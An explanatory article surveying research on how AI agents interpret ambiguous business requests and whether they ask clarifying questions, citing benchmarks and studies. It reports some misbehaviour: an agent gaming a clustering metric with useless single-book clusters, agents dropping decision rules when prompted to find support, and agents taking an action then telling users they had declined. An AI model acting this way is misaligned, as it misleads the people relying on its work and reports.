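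In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs Andon Market, where it hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay, so that their livelihoods don't depend on the agent's judgment alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking its board about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties." It mentions researching and approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards itself. This is only the agent's own account. If it is accurate, Luna asks when it notices that it is stuck or unsure. That rule wouldn't have prevented Mona's egg order, because Mona apparently saw nothing to be unsure about.

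## How agents define terms such as "top customers" in data analysis

A bad definition in a data analysis is harder to notice than a bad purchase, because a list of customers ranked by the wrong measure looks just like one ranked by the right measure. By contrast, when an agent orders 120 eggs for a café without a stove, the staff notice as soon as the eggs arrive.

Suppose a sales director tells an agent to "list our top customers". The request has no answer until someone decides what to rank the customers by and over what period. Here are three made-up customers:

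| Past 12 months | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | **$500,000** | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Gross margin | $40,000 | **$90,000** | $30,000 |
| Orders | 12 | 40 | **310** |
| Items on those orders | 60 | **800** | 310 |
| Revenue growth, in dollars | **+$60,000** | −$10,000 | +$40,000 |
| Revenue growth, in percent | +14% | −3% | **+50%** |
| Revenue, last quarter only | $60,000 | **$95,000** | $35,000 |

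The best measure depends on what the list is for. Margin suits a director who wants to know which customers to work hardest to keep, while order count is better for deciding where to add support staff. The period matters too, since Alder leads on revenue for the year but Birch leads for the last quarter. An agent can also miscount orders, because sales databases often store one row per item. If it counts rows instead of orders, it will put Birch ahead of Cedar.

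### Questions with more than one right answer

Researchers study this problem mostly through text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) built 846 databases in which questions stay ambiguous even after the model has seen the data. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym or the activities that all the gyms share. The best model they tested, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the valid readings of ambiguous questions, compared with 66% for questions with only one valid reading.

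In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the model ask a simulated user for missing information. Expert annotators took 900 clear database tasks and made them ambiguous. They used vague terms such as "elderly people", left out details such as the number of decimal places, and deleted knowledge base entries that explained specialist terms. When GPT-5 could decide for itself when to ask and when to explore the database, it solved 29% of the ambiguous opening questions in the full set of 600 tasks. It solved both the opening question and the follow-up in 17% of the tasks.

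Those scores are from 2025, and the tasks were also hard for other reasons. But one experiment separated asking clarifying questions from writing queries. In a more scripted version of the test, GPT-5 solved only 14.5% of the opening questions. It did much better when the researchers gave it the clarifications that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had obtained. GPT-5's own clarifying questions had evidently limited how well it could write queries.

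*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) ruled out more of the other causes of failure by keeping 171 BIRD-Interact tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve when it had every clarification in advance. The model got 22.8% of them right without any interaction, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user. Some of that gain may have come from exploring the data rather than from questioning the user.

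The model asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task. In 40% of tasks, it didn't ask about at least one ambiguity but still got the right answer, and in another 17% it didn't ask and got the answer wrong. Some of those right answers probably came from sensible guesses rather than luck, but a user who saw only the result couldn't tell which ones.

When Li and colleagues told the agent to ask ten questions instead of two, its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 88.9%, but about half of its questions were then unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. When told to plan its questions first, the agent planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and skipped the rest.

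### The reading that goes unmentioned

A model might give only one reading of an ambiguous request because it can't compute the other, or it might be able to compute both but fail to mention the other. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested these two explanations in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. Each of their 204 tests has three versions of a request that differ in one phrase. Two versions each specify one of the readings, and the third leaves the choice open.

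One request, for "the average rental price per day" of films, can be interpreted in at least two ways. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives ($3 + $1) ÷ 2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6 ÷ 4 = $1.50.

The four recent models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open requests, the prompt asked them to state any assumption that mattered and to add SQL for other readings. Yet in the tests where a model could compute both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The models could recognize a clear request, since they almost never mentioned a choice between readings when the wording settled it.

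The models did worst on ties. In 22 tests, it mattered whether to include everyone tied at the cutoff, and no model gave both readings in more than one of them. An agent asked for the top ten customers may therefore leave out an eleventh with the same revenue as the tenth, without saying so.

Counting caused the largest differences. One question in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting each account once gives 55. The official answer is 2,260 because the benchmark's query counts rows, just as an agent might count Birch's 800 items as orders. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, accepting either one raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. Low scores on such questions are therefore partly due to models choosing a valid reading other than the official one.

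Commercial products vary in how they handle ambiguous questions. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines to answer a question it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the customer's instructions tell it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent relies on such instructions to determine how it handles ambiguity. When these products do answer, they use one interpretation and state it.

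The researchers propose that the agent first list the possible interpretations, then compute each one separately and show the results together. With a simulated user, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognized the intended interpretation, but a busy sales director might not.

Ranking customers by both revenue and margin also lets the agent measure how much a wrong guess would matter instead of estimating it. If both rankings give the same ten customers, the agent doesn't need to ask. If the lists share only three names, it can show both, but that isn't enough when the list determines who gets a discount, because the agent then has to choose one.

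### Many AI analysts, one dataset

A longer analysis involves dozens of these choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one S&P 500 fund and asked them to test six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed. "Volume" can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. Because the share price rose, agents correctly found that volume grew 6.1% a year when measured in dollars but fell 4.6% a year when measured in shares.

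This choice of definition explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same definition, it spanned at most 0.25 points. A one-word clarification would have settled almost all of the disagreement, but it wouldn't have worked for every hypothesis. When the agents tested whether the market had become more efficient, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

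The default criterion depended on the model, as in the shopping experiments. Thirty-four of the 35 OpenAI Codex agents that repeated the test counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Switching models could therefore reverse the reported trend.

Letting the agents review each other's work barely reduced the spread. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have copied the examples without deciding which measure suited the question, so agreement between several agents is weak evidence that they chose the right measure.

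Specifying the quantity to estimate doesn't remove all the variation in agents' results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told their agents exactly what to estimate and ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets and four models. An AI auditor rejected a third of them as invalid. Among the rest, estimates of the relationship between watching TV news and how closely people's policy views match their ideology still ranged from negative to positive. The agents controlled for different numbers of variables, chose different regression methods and combined the election years differently.

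The instructions also affected the conclusions. Agents told to look for supporting evidence, by statistical fishing if necessary, supported the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement on the numbers. Claude Code and Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their methods varied widely, but their estimates were mostly close to those of human research teams. When the prompt told Claude Code to find support for the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, but the agent had dropped its rule for deciding what counted as support.

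A definition of "top customer" needs to cover how the agent gets from the number to the conclusion. If a director asks an agent to "confirm that Alder is still our top customer," the agent can give a yes that looks honest but is based only on revenue.

### Writing the definition down first

Many companies define their metrics in a shared semantic layer, which stores each metric's name and formula. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, notes that models without such definitions compute "revenue", "active users" and "churn" inconsistently.

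An agent can also use shared definitions to decide when to ask. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026), an agent looks up each business term in the company's list of definitions. It goes ahead with "gross revenue", which matches one metric, but asks about "revenue", which matches two. Lee also tried letting the agent's small language model choose between the matches. This avoided a few needless questions but produced four times as many unjustified answers to truly ambiguous requests.

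The evidence for this rule is thin. Lee's final test contained no questions in which a term matched two metrics, and Lee discloses that phrases from the test questions had leaked into the agent during development. Automatic checks were also a weak safeguard, since 8 of the 24 answers that passed them in an earlier round were wrong. The checks rely on the same definitions as the agent, so they can miss a mistake in a definition.

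A semantic layer also covers only the choices its creators anticipated. Xu and colleagues point out that it usually specifies a metric's formula and what to count, but not how to handle ties or which rows to include in a ratio. For example, a company could have a precise definition of "revenue" without having defined "top".

Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, go further and have agents turn the whole goal into a specification before anything is computed. Their example is a subscription business with 965,991 subscriptions and this goal: reduce churn among the 10% that use the service most often by at least 0.1 percentage points, without losing more than $20,000 a month in revenue. The specification would contain roughly this:

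| Part | For this goal |
|---|---|
| Filters | The 10% of subscriptions with the most frequent use |
| Objective | Churn rate, measured within that group |
| Target | A fall of at least 0.1 percentage points |
| Cap | At most $20,000 less revenue a month, over all subscriptions |

Code with no language model then simulates discounts of 5% to 25%, and the same specification always gives the same result. The code recommended a 10% discount over a 15% one, which also met the goal but would have cost more revenue.

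The manager can check each line of the specification separately. If the agent had measured churn over all subscriptions instead of within the group, the same 0.1 points would mean about 966 fewer predicted cancellations, not 97. The manager could easily spot that mistake in the specification but would struggle to find it from a recommendation of "10%" alone.

Other choices are less visible. The system has two measures of churn, the average predicted probability of leaving and the share of subscriptions whose probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, lowering a subscriber's probability from 51% to 49% improves the second measure, but lowering it from 90% to 70% doesn't. Among the options that reach the target, the engine picks the one that loses the least revenue, a preference the manager never stated. It reports the company's other business rules but doesn't enforce them.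 A statistical model of past subscribers estimates the effect of each discount, so the result could be precisely computed and still wrong about how customers would respond to a price cut.

### When the written metric is the problem

Production research agents at Amazon had an explicit metric and still produced something unusable. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments to improve book recommendations. One system sorted books into clusters, then into smaller clusters within those, and so on. Its main metric measured how similar the books in a cluster were at each of three levels:

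weighted coherence = 0.5 × level 1 + 0.3 × level 2 + 0.2 × level 3

The agent raised this score by allowing many more clusters. At the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book. These clusters scored well because a book is perfectly similar to itself, but they were useless to someone browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of cluster usability. Even then, none of the system's 15 runs met its targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size all at once. The agent never questioned whether the targets were compatible. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation and blame the agent for treating the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice."

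The agents did improve the other system, which suggested similar books. A customer's next purchase was among its top six suggestions 1.82 times as often as before. This system had only one metric, which probably made metric fixation harder to detect, since there was no second number to get worse. The researchers say instead that having only one metric meant the system couldn't show fixation.

The coherence formula was open to inspection and had fixed weights, but people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clusters. Writing down a definition lets someone repeat the calculation and object to a particular term, but it doesn't establish that the calculation measures what it is meant to measure. It also makes a wrong choice easier to spot than a missing one. "The ten customers with the highest gross margin over the past 12 months" seems complete, and a director could approve it without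 noticing that it includes a customer who closed their account last week.

An agent can help the reader by showing how the definition affects the result, for example "Birch ranks first by margin, but Alder would rank first by revenue." A director who knows the customers can react to that faster than to a formula. Whether directors would read it is an open question, and Xu and colleagues' next steps include a study of how analysts act on a reported choice.

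## Tests that remove information: do agents notice and ask?

A sales director who gets the wrong list of top customers usually can't tell whether the agent overlooked the ambiguity in "top" or noticed it and guessed. Researchers can tell by deliberately removing information from an instruction. They then know exactly what is missing, so they can check whether the agent asks about it and how much the answer helps.

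### Making a gap on purpose

Most of these tests use the same method. Researchers choose a task that agents can already do, delete a detail from the instruction or make it vague, and still judge the result against the original instruction. They also supply a simulated user, a language model that is given the missing detail and reveals it if the agent asks. They then compare success with the original instruction, with the altered instruction, and with the altered instruction plus the simulated user. Starting with tasks that agents can do is important because an agent that fails a very hard task might have failed with the original instruction too.

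A typical shopping test, in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), removes words such as "black" and "leather" from some instructions, leaving only the product type and price limit. Other instructions stay complete, so needless questions also count as errors.

NoisyToolBench, from 2025, works on a smaller scale. According to Huang and colleagues, it tests whether a model asks for clarification when an instruction is too unclear for a tool call. Newer tests use jobs with dozens of steps, where one wrong assumption early in the job can make all the later steps wrong.

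### LHAW: which gaps matter?

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW* (short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, supplied 100. Another 100 came from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix real software, and 85 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated office. The researchers distinguish four kinds of missing information:

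| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when it is finished | "Write the summary": for whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | Limits, thresholds or methods | "List top customers": top by what? |
| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one? |
| Context | Background that insiders know | "Send the report to the team": which team? |

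A language model picks out details that the researchers could remove and scores each one from 0 to 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would hurt) and guessability (how easily an agent could work it out):

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If a wrong output filename would ruin the task and the agent cannot guess the right one, the filename's priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The two factors multiplied here correspond roughly to *L* and *p* in the value-of-information rule.

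The scores are only estimates, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents on each incomplete task and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical** (121 tasks): every run fails.
- **Divergent** (94 tasks): some runs succeed, and the results vary.
- **Benign** (70 tasks): the agent fills the gap correctly every time, so a question would be wasted.

They threw out tasks where every run reached the same "wrong" result and that result was a valid answer to the shortened instruction. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a valid request for all users. This makes the test cleaner but removes the omissions that are hardest to notice, even though a manager who forgot to type the ages would still get the wrong list.

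The models in LHAW date from late 2025. On MCP-Atlas, these are the shares of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| | Full instruction | Detail removed | Removed, but can ask | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | **78%** | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

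Opus recovered 31 of its 53 lost points by asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every trial, and asked more questions than Opus when it did, but it recovered only 32 of the 58 points it lost.

The researchers chose to make half of these tasks outcome-critical, so the 47% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary omission causes a job to fail. On the outcome-critical tasks, Opus succeeded 14% of the time without asking and 70% with asking. On the benign tasks, its success rate rose from 90% to 100%.

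How often an agent asks also depends on the type of task. On the software tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials and gained nothing from it, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, and its score rose from 69% to 91%.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Pu and colleagues then changed only the description of the user in Sonnet 4.5's prompt. The gain is measured in points of partial progress on the MCP-Atlas tasks, over 300 trials per description.

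| Description of the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor waiting to answer, "do not guess" | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 |

Describing the user as a busy executive cut the number of questions by a third and lowered the score by 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points for each question not asked. The 80 extra questions the agent asked in the supervisor condition raised the score by only 2.3 points, about 0.03 each. So the agent seems to ask its more useful questions first, but the executive description also stopped it from asking some that were worth asking.

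How often the agent asked questions depended on both the missing information and the note. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive. A manager can therefore use a sentence or two to adjust how often an agent interrupts, at least with this model.

### Vague words and missing ones

All 285 LHAW tasks leave out details entirely. Managers are more likely to write something vague, so a smaller experiment in the same paper is arguably more relevant to instructions like "prioritize cheap." It used about 230 variants of the office tasks and created each gap in three ways. One original instruction asked for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gave the exact color code.

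| How the gap was made | The color instruction becomes | Gemini 3 Flash succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Change the background color | 29.6% |
| Made vague | Change it to a specific shade of blue | **19.2%** |
| Made generic | Change it to an appropriate color | 27.5% |

Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but incorrect assumptions, while a deletion may let them notice that something is missing. This is plausible, and worrying for anyone who writes "keep it stocked", because the instruction doesn't look incomplete. But the evidence comes from one model, and the generic wording, which seems just as easy to overlook, did almost no extra harm.

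AM-Bench, the test set by Huang and colleagues, shows the opposite pattern. It covers 48 tasks and 20,160 runs with GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, the newest models in any of these tests (October 2026). With full instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. With gaps, and with nobody answering their questions, success fell to:

| Gap in the… | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
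| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in every row. Huang and colleagues then estimated how agents would have done if someone had answered their questions. Whenever an agent asked one, they replaced its result with the same system's average under full instructions. With this adjustment, estimated success was higher when the goal was missing (36.6%) than when it was ambiguous (31.6%). So the two studies may be consistent. A missing goal does more damage than an ambiguous one if nobody answers, but it is also more likely to prompt a useful question. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer is complete and that the agent uses it perfectly.

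The table shows zero for instructions that left out a rule because agents broke that rule in every task they finished. They finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. A manager who forgets to mention a spending cap creates the same situation, though it is harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about. Answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate only to an estimated 3.2%, because the task didn't look incomplete to them and they rarely asked.

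### Easy questions get asked

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined which gaps in an instruction lead agents to ask a question. It used 69 kinds of software maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

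Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vaguer intentions had a less regular effect. Over four levels of increasing vagueness, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is unclear, the agent has a list of candidates to ask about ("which of these three branches?"), but when the intention is very vague, it has nothing concrete to ask about.

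This is a problem for business instructions such as "keep it stocked", where the target is clear but the intention is vague. The agent has to work out the possible meanings before it can ask about them.

Agents that don't ask about an unclear target usually guess wrong. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 68% when the instruction named the target exactly to 9% when the target was least certain.

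The software around the model, often called the harness, also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open alternative where it more often stopped without a clear question. Across all five combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Most of these models were small by the standards of July 2026, but AM-Bench found that the harness also matters with larger ones. Agents in three of its four harnesses asked in 9–11% of runs with missing information, compared with 27% in the fourth. A company that tests a model in one program and deploys it in another may find that the agent behaves quite differently.

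### Recognizing a gap without raising it

An agent that doesn't ask may have overlooked the missing information, or it may have noticed and carried on. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this, using models from 2025 or earlier and 500 reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, then ran agents in three settings: the full report, the shortened report alone, and the shortened report with a simulated user whom the agent had to question.

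Requiring the models to ask questions helped all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The largest improvement over the shortened report alone was 74%.

The researchers then made questions optional and gave each agent either a full or a shortened report. A neutral prompt said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear. A stronger one said that asking was critical to success.

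| | Neutral: needless questions | Neutral: missed gaps | Strong: needless questions | Strong: missed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | **3%** | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | **6%** |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything. Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, so it must have been able to spot many gaps that it didn't ask about under the neutral prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing the software. These figures include only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code before asking would appear to have missed the gap.

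Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested directly whether models recognize ambiguity, using ordinary question answering instead of agent tasks. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question itself, the models answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

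Saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous may overstate their ability a little. Most of them were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. A model that called 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would also catch 70% of the ambiguous ones, so part of the apparent recognition is just a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when asked whether a question is.

The gap between recognizing and asking is still far too wide for that to explain fully. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. A purchasing agent with a folder full of invoices might also ask less, because it treats having a lot of information as a sign that it has the right information.

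This also matches the data-analysis results, where models often could compute a second reading of a request but didn't mention it. If models can already identify many gaps, a simple remedy is to have the agent list what is unclear about the instruction before it starts. The agent would then need a way to discard trivial doubts, or it would raise those too, as Llama did.

### Penalizing both kinds of mistake

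Counting only the gaps an agent asks about would reward it for asking about everything. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asked five questions and found the same four gaps would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

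HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, with three to five gaps in each. A query might be for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", or for "overcrowded" schools in a database that has no such label. Many gaps appear only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the data but only 11% from the instruction alone.

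These are the results for the database tasks, with models from early 2026:

| | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | **62%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 25% | 15% | 19% |

On the software tasks, success fell from 64–88% to 2–12%. Elfeki and colleagues think models fall back on common engineering practice and don't notice that the task needs something else.

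The drops occur partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 15% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is 38%, which happens to be Opus's score. An agent that finds most of the gaps would fail this test, though in an office it would often do a good enough job.

Opus also sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 9 of 20 failures on the database tasks that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong objective or making things up.

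Elfeki and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the fraction of gaps it had found was added to its score. Precision, recall and task success all rose on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when it lacks information.

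In a task with four gaps, the reward for finding one is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap. That low threshold makes sense when every gap is fatal, as in HiL-Bench, but an agent trained this way might pester a manager about details that barely matter.

### Pairs of tasks where one should go ahead

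*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard against agents that always ask. It has 263 pairs of tasks that differ by a single change. The agent should act in one version, where everything is in order, and decline or ask in the other, where something is wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random between acting and declining can't beat 25% on average.

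Of 17 models from spring 2026 or earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Opus correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%. On the gaps most like loose instructions, the best scores were 69.4% when a detail was missing (Gemini) and 53.3% when the requested action was ambiguous (the open model GLM-5).

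On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they shouldn't. If the two skills were unrelated, a model would get both tasks in a pair right about 48% of the time (0.806 × 0.591), and the actual average was 45.7%. A model's accuracy on a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will notice a problem in a nearly identical one. AM-Bench supports this. Two versions of GPT-5.6 ranked first and second of five models with full instructions, but last and second-to-last when something was unclear or missing.

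Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. Ji and colleagues also found that agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a shared, live system (64.0%) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). Under the value-of-information rule, agents should give great weight to the size of the possible loss, but these agents seem to respond mostly to whether something looks unclear.

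In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they had declined. A related mistake is to cancel a flight before checking whether a replacement is available, because by then it is too late to ask the user.

AgentAbstain gives equal credit for refusing and for asking a question, so its scores don't show how often the agent asked for what it needed. A purchasing agent that refused every ambiguous order would do well on half the test but leave those orders unfilled.

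### When permission to ask lowers success

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on four kinds of faulty instruction: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, and ambiguous wording. On operating-system and database tasks, where the agent could explore the system itself, letting it ask questions raised success by about 20 points on average when a value was missing or wrong. When the goal was unclear, six of the seven models gained less than 11 points. A user can easily supply a missing number, but an agent that has misunderstood the purpose of a job may ask about the wrong thing.

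On tasks that used outside services, agents succeeded less often when they could ask questions, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Some agents switched into conversation and broke the strict format that the services require. Others mistook an ordinary technical error for a problem with the instruction and gave up when they could have tried again. Asking also had less room to help, since ambiguous wording had reduced success on these tasks by only about an eighth. Newer models probably make fewer formatting mistakes, but any agent that can hand a problem back to the user can still do so instead of trying again.

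Even when agents had the option to ask, they took a high-risk action without first asking or refusing in more than 70% of cases where an instruction rested on a false assumption or lacked a value.

### How simulated users flatter the agent

Simulated users in these tests answer immediately, so the agent never has to wait for a reply while a problem gets worse, such as stock running out. Few of the tests penalize the agent for taking up the user's time. LHAW reports the gain per question but doesn't specify how large a gain would justify an interruption.

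Simulated users also know the answer and usually give it in full. HiL-Bench's user returns the exact missing detail if the question is specific enough, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. This makes scores easy to reproduce, but it penalizes open questions, which can uncover something the agent never thought of. A real manager might answer a clumsy question helpfully, or respond to a good one with "whatever you think is best." In the planning study by Tang and colleagues, people left out the crucial fact far more often than the language model that stood in for them.

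Bao and colleagues tried to make their users more lifelike by giving them five decision-making styles. Agents succeeded in about 70% of tasks when the user was hurried and spontaneous, but only 57% when the user avoided committing to anything. Even the avoidant user, though, was played by a language model and had a definite intention to reveal.

The gaps are somewhat artificial. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real ones that people had judged incomplete, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts. This extra material gives an agent more clues, but it could also make the report look complete.

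More fundamentally, nearly all of these tests assume one hidden correct answer. HiL-Bench requires one, and also excludes any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a standard default. This fairly tests whether agents ask when they must, but it leaves out the many cases where a sensible assumption would do, and those where the user has no exact answer. Unlike the spreadsheet's author, who had a particular blue in mind, a manager who says "prioritize cheap" may never have decided how much extra to pay for coffee that people like.

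Most of the tests therefore remove facts and don't examine how agents handle trade-offs between values. An agent could score perfectly by asking for every missing filename, date and threshold, and still buy the cheapest coffee without mentioning taste.

A test of trade-offs would need a different kind of score. Researchers could give several simulated managers the same instruction but different priorities. One might care mainly about this month's bill and another about complaints from staff. The agent would be scored on how far its order falls short of the best available one for each manager, with a penalty for every question. It would score well by asking only when the managers' best orders differ a lot. Testing with real managers would be better still, because some would only discover what they wanted when the agent asked.

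## What makes a question useful: timing, content and training

When an agent questions a simulated user, the outcome depends on whether it noticed that information was missing, how it worded the question, when it asked and how useful the answer still was by then. To isolate the effect of timing, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, prevented the agent from asking and supplied the missing detail themselves at a set point in the job.

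### When the answer arrives

Gulati and colleagues gave models 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and varied when the missing information arrived. They based the timing on how many actions each model took, on average, with the full instruction. If the average was 20, an answer "at 10%" arrived at about the second action. The answer was worded as an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They compared five arrival points with a full instruction from the start and with no answer at all, in over 6,000 runs with late-2025 models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

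These are the percentages of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and the software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro):

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40 | **78** | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool use | 33 | **46** | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
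| Goal, software | 46 | **86** | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Constraint, software | 56 | **81** | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Input, software | 63 | **100** | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

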